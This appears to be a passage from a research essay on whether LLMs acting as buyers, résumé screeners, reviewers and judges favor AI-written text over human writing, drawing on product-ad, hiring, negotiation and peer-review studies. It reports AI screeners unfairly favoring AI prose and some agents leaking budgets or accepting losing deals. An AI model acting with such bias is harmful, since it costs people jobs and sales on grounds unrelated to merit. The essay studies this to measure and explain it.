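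Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the study's public records and found that the order effects were larger than the published averages suggest. In the runs that recorded position, order alone typically decided about 40 percent of the pairs. After Żatuchin removed those pairs, Llama 3.1's rate of choosing its own product ads rose from 63 to 83 percent. The records also show that only 93 of the 100 papers went into the published runs. These results don't undermine the main finding, but the order effects suggest that in a real market many deals would go to whichever offer the buyer read first.

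The preprint's title described LLMs as favoring "their own generated content", which would be self-preference, an LLM's tendency to rate its own output above that of people or other models. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, tested this by comparing how often each LLM chose its own texts and those of the other four. After adjusting for how attractive each writer's texts were in general and how strongly each buyer leaned toward AI text, an LLM's own writing had an advantage of 1.9 points. The margin of error ran from −0.8 to 4.6, so the true figure could be zero. The test would almost certainly have detected an advantage of 5 points.

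All five LLMs preferred GPT-4's product ads to human-written ones, at rates between 77 and 95 percent. This supports the claim that AI bias works against humans as a class, since a human seller would have been at a disadvantage with any of the five. It also means that a seller who wants to appeal to AI buyers doesn't need to know which LLM the buyer uses.

But the LLMs don't seem to have favored AI authorship as such, because GPT-3.5's ads did much worse than GPT-4's. Similarly, in *E-GEO* (2025), seven LLMs rewrote product descriptions so that other LLMs would rank them higher. Rewrites by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally moved products up, while rewrites by the weaker GPT-4o-mini moved them down. AI buyers apparently prefer a way of writing that stronger LLMs produce and weaker ones don't.

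Neither length nor salesmanship seems likely to explain that way of writing. Length was a possibility because Laurito and colleagues mention a limit only for the abstracts, but in *E-GEO*, making a description longer had almost no relation to its gain in rank. Early AI ads tended to oversell, so for the preprint, Laurito's team also tried a prompt that didn't ask for an attractive ad. GPT-4 still chose its own ads 87 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent before.

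The study by Kulveit and colleagues showed only that AI models are biased toward AI prose, though Landymore's *New Research Finds That ChatGPT Secretly Has a Deep Anti-Human Bias* presented it as showing a bias toward other AIs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that their LLMs may have reacted only to regularities of style, but maintain that this is still a mistake, because an ad's style is poor evidence about the product. This leaves open whether an AI buyer would also react to a label or a stated identity.

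### An old bias or a new one

The preference might also reflect an existing human prejudice. Earlier research cited by Laurito and colleagues found that LLMs make covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. Human writing sometimes carries signs of the writer's race, class or nationality, which AI writing mostly lacks. An LLM that marked down texts with such signs would favor AI texts on average, even if it had no bias against humans in general.

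Laurito and colleagues suspect that both kinds of bias are at work, but their data can't separate them. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) classes the preference for LLM text as a new bias because it is unlikely to come from the training data. An LLM could hardly have learned to prefer AI prose from text that people wrote before AI prose existed, but it could have learned from that text to rate certain kinds of human writing lower, which would give AI prose an advantage.

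If LLMs' preference for AI text is partly a social bias, it falls hardest on people who already face discrimination. Laurito and colleagues point out that these people may also have the least access to good AI. Researchers could test this by checking whether LLMs prefer AI text more strongly when the human writer belongs to such a group.

### Newer models and real decisions

The five LLMs date from 2023 and 2024, which is very old for this field. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three experiments on current models. Żatuchin's analysis uses the original data.

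The old results may not carry over to current models, which can usually tell when a text is AI-written. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked 72 models whether a person or an AI had written various texts. GPT-4o, released in 2024, judged the prose correctly 55 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The LLMs that Laurito and colleagues tested are of about GPT-4o's generation or older, so they probably reacted to AI style without reliably identifying its source. Recognizing AI-written text could strengthen current models' preference for it, if they favor text they know is AI-written, or weaken the preference, if they discount the style.

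The preference may also depend on the type of text. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had AI models choose between human and AI passages of literary prose. When the passages were unlabeled, the models picked the AI one 49.5 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

The evidence from real decisions is more mixed than the evidence from experiments. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three large machine learning conferences, using word frequencies to detect where authors or reviewers had used LLMs. At one conference, the ratings looked like AI favoring AI, since LLM-assisted reviews rated ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, on a scale of 1 to 10, but rated LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

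Sharma and colleagues found a better explanation for most of the extra leniency toward LLM-assisted papers. LLM-assisted reviews were lenient toward weak papers in general, and LLM-assisted papers were more often weak. When they compared reviews of the same paper, the extra leniency fell from 0.38 points to 0.10, which could be due to chance. They also had GPT-4o write complete reviews. Among accepted papers, where quality varied less, these reviews were no more lenient toward LLM-assisted papers than toward others.

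This objection doesn't apply to Żatuchin's re-analysis or the product experiment, because both descriptions in each pair were of the same item. The peer-review results do show that general leniency is easy to mistake for favoritism in ordinary records. But they are not strong evidence that the preference is absent, because one of the analyses still found extra leniency toward LLM-assisted papers of middling quality, the sample contained few LLM-assisted papers, and human reviewers could overrule the LLM's suggestions. Reviewers also scored papers one at a time, and a slight preference that hardly changes a score might still decide most choices between two nearly equal offers.

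### A gate tax

Laurito and colleagues describe two ways the bias could harm people on a large scale. In the more conservative scenario, LLMs remain tools that firms and institutions use to sort through large numbers of pitches, and the LLMs favor pitches written with help from a leading LLM. People who write, bid or negotiate without AI help then have to buy access to a leading LLM or lose deals. Laurito and colleagues call the price of this access a "gate tax".

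Suppose the bias puts the freelance translator from the earlier example at a 5-dollar disadvantage on every job, and a writing assistant that removes it costs 20 dollars a month. A translator with ten jobs a month can pay 20 dollars for the assistant to avoid losing 50. For one with two jobs, it is cheaper to skip the assistant and cut the price of each job by 5 dollars, losing 10 in total. The price of the assistant therefore caps the busy translator's loss, and the bias takes a larger share of earnings from people who sell only occasionally.

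The obstacles include money and, as the authors also mention, social and cultural capital, such as knowing which tools to use and how to use them. The *E-GEO* results suggest that this knowledge matters, since a seller who used the wrong chatbot for a rewrite would have ranked lower than one who did nothing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang looked for the same kind of preference in hiring, where applicants increasingly use LLMs to refine their résumés.

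Laurito and colleagues argue that those who pay also suffer an injustice, because they spend money only to avoid a buyer's mistake. If every translator bought the assistant, the bias would no longer affect who got the job. The publisher would receive the same translations as before, and each translator would be 20 dollars a month poorer. Laurito and colleagues accept that AI writing help could widen the gap between rich and poor even without bias. An assistant that helps a translator explain real strengths gives the publisher something useful, and paying for that is an ordinary business expense.

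### AI firms that trade with one another

In the second scenario, which the authors call speculative, people can't avoid the disadvantage by paying. AI agents, and firms built closely around their own LLMs, participate independently in the economy and keep the best text generation for themselves. AI buyers prefer the style of their offers, which outsiders can't reproduce, so AI firms gradually come to trade mostly with each other. Human sellers lose customers even when their work is just as good and costs no more.

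The experiments support this scenario less than they support the gate tax. The scenario requires ordinary sellers to lose access to the best LLMs, but at present they can ask an off-the-shelf chatbot for a rewrite. It also requires a preference for the prose of an ad to carry over into lasting business relationships. The LLMs in the study saw two short texts, with no prices and no record of past dealings. An AI firm that had worked with a reliable human supplier for a year would have much better evidence than the supplier's prose style.

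In either scenario, the authors expect people who lose deals to suffer further losses because they have less capital, are left out of networks, and fall behind in ways that give later buyers a sound statistical reason to choose against them. These mechanisms come from research on discrimination among people, where the effects can sometimes last for generations, and the authors haven't measured them for AI buyers. The mechanisms also depend on the bias lasting. Becker's theory implies that perfect competition would eventually remove the bias's effects, but in later models with more market friction, the bias can persist.

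## The case that the real divide is between good and poor AI assistance

If people can escape the bias by paying the gate tax, those who lose deals to it do so because they have weak AI help or none. Others may keep up or gain, so people as a class need not decline. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) divides the possible gaps into availability (whether someone has an agent at all), quality (how good it is) and quantity (how many they can run). It also points out that some people go without agents by choice.

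AI help could also narrow gaps that already exist. In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy), the economist Peyman Shahidi explains that people hire human intermediaries because it costs less than doing the work themselves, or because the intermediaries know more or have more experience with that kind of deal. AI agents could fill the same role. A household that buys a car once in ten years faces a dealer who sells several a week, and a cheap agent could make up for some of that difference in experience. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) predicts that agents will create new inequalities, but also weaken the power that online platforms now have over their users.

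### Project Deal

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market the company set up in December 2025 for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each participant got a $100 budget and a Claude agent with instructions based on the interview. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

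Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants learned which market was real only after a survey. It was one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People then met to hand over the goods.

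Opus users did better on most measures. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
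| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

Opus sellers got 2.68 dollars more on average, about 13 percent of the mean price of 20.05 dollars. That difference is more than a fifth of the median price of 12 dollars, but the mean, which a few expensive items pulled up, is the fairer comparison for an average difference. Some gaps were much larger. The same buyer paid 38 dollars for one participant's broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and 65 when Opus did. Anthropic randomized who got which model but couldn't randomize which agents ended up trading, so the price gaps may partly reflect Opus finding more eager buyers.

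The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. If the two ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, complaints from Haiku users in the two roles could have canceled out. The rankings are more informative. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split is compatible with chance, but the sample is too small to rule out that many people noticed a difference. Noticing would be even harder in an ordinary market, because someone who sells a bike for 38 dollars never sees the sale at 65.

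### Why bargaining skill is a separate cause

The choice rule gives the most that a seller can charge, but it doesn't determine the price. If the translator would work for 40 dollars and the publisher would pay up to 60, any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. Write *m* for the seller's minimum, *M* for the buyer's maximum, and θ for the share of the range that the seller wins. Then

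price = *m* + θ × (*M* − *m*)

Bargaining skill changes θ. AI-favoring bias and a lower AI price change *M* instead. Here is what each does to the fee of a translator whose minimum is 40 dollars:

| AI supplier's price | Bias *b* | Translator's share θ | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 50% | 50.00 |
| 60 | 5 | 50% | 47.50 |
| 45 | 0 | 50% | 42.50 |
| 60 | 0 | 20% | 44.00 |

In the last row, the publisher has a better negotiator. The translator keeps the job but loses 6 dollars, even though the software is unbiased and AI translation is no cheaper than before.

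Fees alone wouldn't show which of these had happened. If translators without AI agents earned less from AI buyers than translators with them, that would look like AI favoring AI. If fees fell as more publishers adopted AI negotiators, that would look like stronger competition from AI translation. Fixed prices would help separate the causes. Suppose the translator posts a price of 58 dollars and refuses to haggle. An unbiased publisher whose alternative costs 60 accepts, however good its negotiator is, while a publisher with a bias of 5 turns the translator down.

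Project Deal fits the skill explanation best. Every agent was a version of Claude, so a preference for AI over people can't explain the gaps. Opus buyers paid Opus sellers $18.63 on average, less than the $24.18 Haiku buyers paid them, so Opus buyers weren't rewarding their own model with higher prices. Labor substitution doesn't explain the results either, since AI did all the negotiating in every market and the participants were selling possessions, not work.

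The range also limits how much skill can matter. At an AI price of 45 dollars, the translator and publisher have only 5 dollars to divide.

### How much models differ as negotiators

The gaps can be larger with weaker models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine LLMs haggle over cars, electronics and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. They used DeepSeek-R1 negotiating against itself as the baseline, then replaced one side with a weaker model.

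Weak sellers took in 7 to 14 percent less than the baseline, while weak buyers paid only 1 to 2 percent more. The sellers' costs stayed the same, so their profits fell by a larger percentage than their revenue. Across the wider set of models, the choice of seller also mattered more than the choice of buyer. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer moved the average discount by at most 2.6 points. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points.

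These models are old, and the evidence from newer ones is more mixed on whether a stronger model gets a better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which the buyer knew more about demand than the seller did. Within one company's range, the stronger model did slightly better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 percent of the gains from the deal and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2 percent. But paying for a leading model doesn't guarantee a good negotiator. Alibaba's top model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to other companies' top models, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 percent.

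A leading model does protect against the worst mistakes. In the same experiments, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6 percent, and the top tier never did.

An agent can also cost its user money by choosing the wrong seller before any haggling starts. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had AI assistants find restaurants and contractors for simulated customers. When a search returned a hundred results instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that long lists brought in more poor offers early on and that the assistants accepted them too readily.

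### The person giving the instructions

Two people with the same model may still get different results. Imas, Lee and Misra (*Agentic Interactions*, 2026) asked participants to write instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used car. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Everyone had the same goal and could test their instructions as often as they liked. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated the same deal themselves.

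Imas and his coauthors call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest it may be a new source of inequality. According to Imas's slides on the study, participants' personal characteristics accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in outcomes, and better models made "not much of a difference".

In Project Deal, by contrast, participants who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't sell more. They sold at higher prices, but their asking prices were also higher, and once Anthropic allowed for that, the instruction had no reliable effect on their selling prices or on what they paid as buyers. One likely reason is that Claude interviewed participants and the researchers set up the agents' instructions from the answers, so nobody needed to be good at writing instructions. In the used-car study, participants had to write a whole strategy themselves. If this explanation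 is right, a good interview could remove much of the disadvantage of people who are bad at instructing AI.

Some instructions clearly matter. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the level of patience set in the agents' instructions accounted for 90 percent of the variation that the design produced in the split. The best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so that few ordinary users could be expected to know it.

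### People with no agent at all

All 69 participants in Project Deal had an agent. The experiment therefore shows the disadvantage of having a worse agent, but not whether someone who haggled in person would have done worse than a Haiku user or better than an Opus user.

Other studies suggest that the answer depends on the agent. In *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5 matched or beat business-school students who had taken a semester of negotiation classes and been coached just before the task. Most people have no such training, so they would probably do worse against it.

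But a weak agent can be worse than none. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people tended to settle at $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini drifted toward $225,000, the least the seller could accept, whichever side they were on. That is an excellent result for a buyer, but a seller would have done better without the agent. Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that some buyer agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the list price a shopper could have paid without an agent.

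Unassisted people may also benefit from other people's agents. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. Each color was worth different amounts to different players. In one version, players could let an AI make their moves, and the others couldn't see who had done so. Players who never used the AI to make offers captured 21.8 percent of the group's largest possible gain, compared with 20.1 percent for those who did and 17.9 percent for players in all-human groups.

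After correction for multiple comparisons, the gain over all-human groups could be due to chance, and better players may have been more likely to refuse the AI. Still, the result gives no sign that the agents exploited people who didn't have one. A good chip trade makes both sides better off, unlike haggling over a bike, where every dollar one side gains comes from the other, and the AI tended to propose larger trades than people did. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that LLMs in a bargaining game accepted most offers, which would also help the people they traded with.

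### Listings rewritten for AI buyers

AI help can win sales without any negotiation. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports an experiment where an AI rewrote a seller's product description to appeal to an AI buyer. The researchers showed the buyer eight competing products 200 times, shuffling their positions, and recorded how often it chose each one. They picked one product at random from those that had sold and gave an LLM its features, a picture of the page and every product's market share. The LLM was told to rewrite the description without inventing features, and the researchers repeated the 200 trials with the new version.

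The product's market share rose by an average of 2.69 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.83 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.64 with GPT-4.1. But in three quarters of the combinations of product type and buyer, the new description made no statistically significant difference. In the rest, the effect was sometimes large. A phone cover, for example, gained 23.6 points with Gemini.

A product that starts with an eighth of the sales would have to cut its price by roughly 24 percent to gain the same 5.64 percentage points, based on the study's estimate of how GPT-4.1 responds to price. Since the shares always add up to 100 percent, the seven sellers who kept their old descriptions together lost what the eighth gained.

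This supports the view that sellers with AI help can take business from sellers without it, but it doesn't show why the rewrites worked. They may have put the product's real strengths first, or the assistant may have helped the seller exploit the LLMs' bias toward AI prose. A comparison with rewrites by human copywriters who had the same sales data could distinguish between these explanations. The experiment also changed only one seller's description at a time, so the advantage might shrink if all eight sellers had the same help.

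### What assistance leaves untouched

Critics can object that a writing assistant hides a person's style but not the fact that they are human. If the publisher's software favors AI suppliers because they are AI, a freelance translator with a polished pitch is still at a disadvantage. Assistance also doesn't prevent replacement, since no pitch or negotiating strategy can make a publisher pay 40 dollars for something it can get for 6.

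One reply to the first point is that a person can send an AI agent instead of a pitch. The publisher's software would then deal with an AI counterpart, and a preference for such counterparts might work in the translator's favor. This works best for someone selling a bike, because the buyer has little reason to care who owns it. A publisher usually wants to know who will do the translation, and an employer has to know whom it is hiring, so a preference about the person could remain.

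The reply to the second point is that AI can help with the work as well as the selling. Suppose a translator who needs 40 dollars for a full translation instead buys an AI draft for 6 dollars and checks it in a fifth of the time. The translator now needs 8 dollars for the checking, or 14 in total. If the publisher values the checked version at 10 dollars more than the unedited one, the translator can charge up to 16 dollars and stay in business. If checking adds only 5 dollars of value, the translator can charge at most 11 dollars, which again is too little to cover costs.

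So good assistance can protect people from replacement as long as they add enough to what AI does alone, though it may not protect all of them. A translator who only checks AI drafts can handle five times as many manuals. Unless publishers order five times as many, some translators will need other work, and if orders don't grow at all, four out of five will.

Whether people as a class lose economic ground also depends on who has the better agents. In Project Deal, any money a Haiku user lost on price went to a colleague, so the employees as a group lost nothing. Zhu, Sun and colleagues worry about shoppers relying on small models on their phones while large merchants run the most capable ones. The shoppers' losses would then go to the merchants' owners, who are also people but far fewer in number.

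## Does the preference remain when quality is equal?

If AI-made offers are better, a buyer that prefers them is using sound judgment. The difference then belongs in *v*, and a person who loses the deal loses it to labor substitution. Only a preference that remains between equally good offers counts toward *b*. Measuring how much of the preference remains when quality is held equal would therefore help considerably in deciding between the two views.

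What counts as quality depends on what the text is for. A publisher who buys a translation is buying the text itself, so better prose is worth more money. An employer reads a résumé only as evidence about the applicant, and an LLM can improve the résumé without making the applicant any better at the job. Two résumés for the same person can differ both in the facts they mention and in how well they read. It is sensible for a screener to favor the one with more relevant facts, but favoring the one that reads better is a mistake unless the job involves writing or good prose is a reliable sign of a good worker.

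Good prose in a job application is a weaker sign of ability than it used to be, because LLMs have removed most of the effort of writing it. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* that application materials were credible because only able people found it worth the effort to produce good ones.

### Rewriting 2,245 résumés

Xu and colleagues ran the most detailed hiring experiment (latest version June 2026). They started with 2,484 anonymous résumés from the website LiveCareer, written by job seekers in 24 occupations before LLMs were widely used. They kept the 2,245 that had a usable summary, the paragraph in which applicants describe their experience and goals. The summaries were typically about 50 words long.

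The researchers then tested seven LLMs: OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, plus DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5-72B, Llama 3.3-70B and Mistral-7B. They added two very small versions of Llama to see whether size mattered. Each LLM read the résumé without its summary and wrote a replacement of 30 to 80 words. The jobs, education and skills stayed the same, so both versions described the same applicant. The LLM then acted as a screener. It saw its own summary and the human one in random order, without the rest of the résumé, and had to pick the stronger candidate.

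Xu and colleagues measure bias as the gap between two selection rates. If an LLM picks its own summary 91 times out of 100 and the human one 9 times, the bias is 82 percent. An LLM that chose at random would score zero. This scale makes results look larger than the win rates Laurito and colleagues reported. LLMs chose GPT-4's product ads 89 percent of the time, for example, which would be a bias of 78 percent on this scale.

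Before any adjustment for quality, eight of the nine LLMs favored their own summaries, with gaps from 26 to 98 percent. The researchers then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much each feature of a summary affected the choice. The features included length, tone, grammar, and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. When two summaries scored the same on all of these, the six larger models still had gaps of 67 to 82 percent. The version Xu and colleagues published in October 2025 gave a range of 68 to 92 percent.

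They also recruited 18 people online, who each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B kept choosing their own summaries even where people thought the human one was better, which better writing can't easily explain. But the people and the LLMs had different tasks. The people could open the full résumé and judged which summary represented it more effectively, while the LLMs saw only the summaries and judged which candidate was stronger. The sample was also small, with three people for each pairing.

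### Facts that the human summaries left out

The bigger problem is that the LLMs could draw on the whole résumé. In one example from the study, an applicant's own summary mentions an interest in customer service, a friendly attitude and a knack for solving network problems. GPT-4-turbo's summary of the same person adds a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in Twi, top customer satisfaction ratings, and experience in education and healthcare. A screener that sees only the two summaries has good reason to pick GPT-4-turbo's. The regression can correct for some of this because it includes how closely a summary matches the rest of the résumé, but it doesn't measure how impressive the extra facts are.

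A second version of the experiment largely avoids the problem by having the LLMs polish the applicant's own summary, with instructions to keep every claim and add none. The table gives the gaps after adjusting for text features, converted from the study's regression coefficients.

| LLM | Gap with a new summary | Gap with a polished summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 79% | 69% |
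| Qwen 2.5-72B | 78% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 12% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | −1% | −6% |

GPT-4o's gap falls by 33 points and Qwen's by 31, which suggests that much of their original preference came from the content of the new summaries rather than their wording. The other large models' gaps change less. All six models still have gaps of 47 percent or more, so they picked the polished version at least about three times out of four.

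This is the best evidence that LLMs prefer AI text even when the applicant and the stated facts are the same, though it is imperfect because the LLMs didn't always follow their instructions. When one applicant claimed a "proven ability to establish rapport with clients", Llama 3.3-70B wrote of strong rapport and added that it fostered "a positive and productive experience". GPT-4o changed little besides the grammar in the same summary.

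The experiment also doesn't show that the writing was equally good. The polished versions were probably clearer, since the polishing was meant to make them so. An employer hiring a copywriter might reasonably care about that, but one hiring a mechanic would gain very little from it. So for most jobs, a gap this large looks more like bias than judgment, at least when the screener has nothing else to read.

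### From summaries to shortlists

Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in the 24 occupations, using LLMs to screen applicants. In each round, five applicants each appeared twice, once with a summary they had written and once with one written by the screening LLM. The LLM chose four of the ten summaries for interviews, so an unbiased screener would have picked two of each kind on average. The researchers ran 30 rounds per occupation with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B as screeners. Depending on the occupation, summaries written by the screener's model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than the applicants' own. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting and narrowest in areas such as agriculture and automotive work.

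If "60 percent more likely" is a ratio, AI summaries took about 2.5 of the four places in the worst-affected occupation. If it is a gap in percentage points, as it is elsewhere in the study by Xu and colleagues, AI summaries took more than three. Either way, the bias changes who gets an interview, but that alone needn't change how many people the employer hires.

The evidence that applicants should find out which LLM the employer uses is much weaker. When the screeners compared their own summaries with another model's, and the researchers adjusted for text features, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own by 12 percent over GPT-4o's and 15.5 percent over Llama's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama had almost no preference. When the researchers adjusted for people's judgments of quality instead, none of the three models showed a self-preference distinguishable from chance.

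The simulated hiring compared summaries written by the screening LLM only with human-written ones, so a summary by any good LLM might have done just as well. This would fit Żatuchin's finding that LLMs share a preference for AI text.

### How an unsure judge can seem to favor itself

Self-preference first drew attention because developers use LLMs to grade other LLMs' answers. A strong model that picks its own answer may have given the better one. Żatuchin cites research which found that, on tasks with checkable answers, strong models were mostly right when they preferred their own. Researchers have therefore focused on questions where the grading model's answer was worse than its rival's, and counted how often it still chose its own.

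*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) shows that this count can still mislead. When a model gets a question wrong, it is usually because the question is hard for it, so it may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right.

An LLM can vote for its own answers more often than they deserve without preferring its own work, because it may be guessing on questions it can't solve. Suppose an LLM and a rival answer 100 questions. Only the LLM is right on 60 of them, and only the rival is right on the other 40. When the LLM judges each pair of answers, it picks its own 55 times on the 60 questions it could solve. On the 40 it couldn't solve, it guesses, and picks its own 20 times. It has voted for itself 75 times but deserved only 60 votes, an apparent bias of 15 points, and it chose its own answer on 50 percent of the questions it got wrong.

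Roytburg and colleagues separate guessing from bias by swapping out the judge's answer. For each of the 40 questions, they keep the rival's right answer and replace the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. The question is just as hard as before, but the judge no longer has an answer of its own to favor. Self-preference is then

share of votes for its own wrong answer − share of votes for another model's wrong answer

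Suppose the judge votes for the other model's wrong answer 20 times out of 40, or 50% of the time. If it votes for its own wrong answer equally often, the difference is zero. If it votes for its own wrong answer 24 times out of 40, or 60% of the time, the difference is 10 percentage points of real self-preference.

The researchers applied this baseline to the setups of four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the older method measured. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44 percent showed zero or negative self-preference.

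Some bias remained after the correction, more often in larger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62 percent of the time before the correction, and 19 points of that remained afterward. For GPT-4 on news summaries, the figure fell from 49 percent to −18 points, which means GPT-4 was more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for its own.

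Two wrong answers may not be equally convincing, so Roytburg and colleagues ran a check using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a different control and also found no general self-preference. Twenty LLMs answered 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other LLMs, from OpenAI and Google, scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated answers within a quarter of a point as equally good. Each of the twenty LLMs then chose between equally good answers. The researchers compared how often it chose its own answer with how often it chose a given answer when other models had written both. Eight LLMs favored their own answers, nine disfavored them and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently chose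 its own answer in 19 percent of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42 percent for answers by other models.

### Whether this objection reaches résumés and sales pitches

Roytburg and colleagues tested models on mathematics, coding, multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension, translation, truthfulness, following instructions and summarizing news. They didn't include résumés or sales pitches, and they compared models' answers with one another, not with human writing.

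Their objection therefore weakens the case that LLMs favor themselves over other LLMs much more than the case that LLMs favor AI text over human text. In the résumé experiment, every pair contained one human and one AI summary in random order. A screener that guessed would have picked each kind half the time and shown no gap, so guessing can't explain a gap of 47 or 82 percent.

Yang and colleagues' method would also be hard to apply to human writing, because its graders are LLMs. If they share a bias toward AI prose, they will score an AI text above a human text that people find just as good, and the method won't count the two as equal. Agreement among AI graders doesn't rule out a shared bias. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

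Uncertainty could still affect hiring in another way, because a screener that can't tell two candidates apart might use style as a clue to their quality. This would be a kind of statistical discrimination, so the preference should shrink when the screener gets better evidence.

### Giving the screener more to read

Pagan and colleagues tested something close to this in November 2026, with newer models. For each of ten jobs, eleven LLMs wrote cover letters for 50 candidates. Nine LLMs then each scored the candidates from 1 to 10 based on the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together. The CV-only scores rank the candidates without any influence from an AI writer.

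When the screeners saw only the letter, the most favored writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, raised a candidate's score 0.45 points above the average for all writers. When they also saw the CV, no writer raised it more than 0.12 points above the average. For comparison, strong candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderate ones on their CVs alone. With the CV in view, the screeners agreed less about which LLM had written the best letter but agreed about the candidates as much as before.

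Small differences can still decide who makes a shortlist. In the most unfavorable combination, all the strong candidates used Llama 3.1-8B, a small free model that runs on a laptop, and all the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the 25 strong candidates then missed the shortlist because of the LLM they used, and about two more would have missed it even if everyone had used the same one.

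This suggests that the gaps in the résumé experiment, where screeners read only summaries, would be smaller at a firm whose software reads the whole application. Pagan and colleagues couldn't measure how much smaller, because they had no human-written letters. They expect people who don't use AI to be at a greater disadvantage than people who use a weak model. They also didn't compare the LLMs' assessments of the candidates with human judgment, and none of the candidates had actually applied for the jobs.

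### Reviewers and search systems

Peer review offers a way to measure quality separately, because several people score the same paper. In the best-controlled study of LLM reviewers, Sharma and colleagues found that most of the apparent favoritism toward LLM-assisted papers disappeared when they compared reviews of the same paper. They also set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality, sorted the papers into four groups by that score, and compared the remaining reviews within each group. LLM-assisted reviewers showed no statistically significant extra leniency toward LLM-assisted papers in any of the four groups, and in one group the difference was in the opposite direction.

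However, a single reviewer's score is a rough measure of quality, and some of the groups were small. The largest difference, 0.37 points, was among the best papers, but only 29 of those were LLM-assisted, so a real effect of that size could go undetected.

In the reviews that GPT-4o wrote without human help, poor judgment looked like favoritism, as it did with the judge that guesses. GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. This helps weak papers most, and LLM-assisted papers were more often weak. Across all papers from one conference, GPT-4o seemed to give LLM-assisted papers an extra 0.63 points, but this advantage disappeared among accepted papers.

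LLM reviewers may also score human-written papers lower because of their content. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, the LLM reviewers kept giving low scores to some human-written papers that discussed topics such as risk and fairness, even after several revisions, although human judges found those papers valuable. If people write more such papers than LLMs do, lower scores for that content will look like a preference for AI authors.

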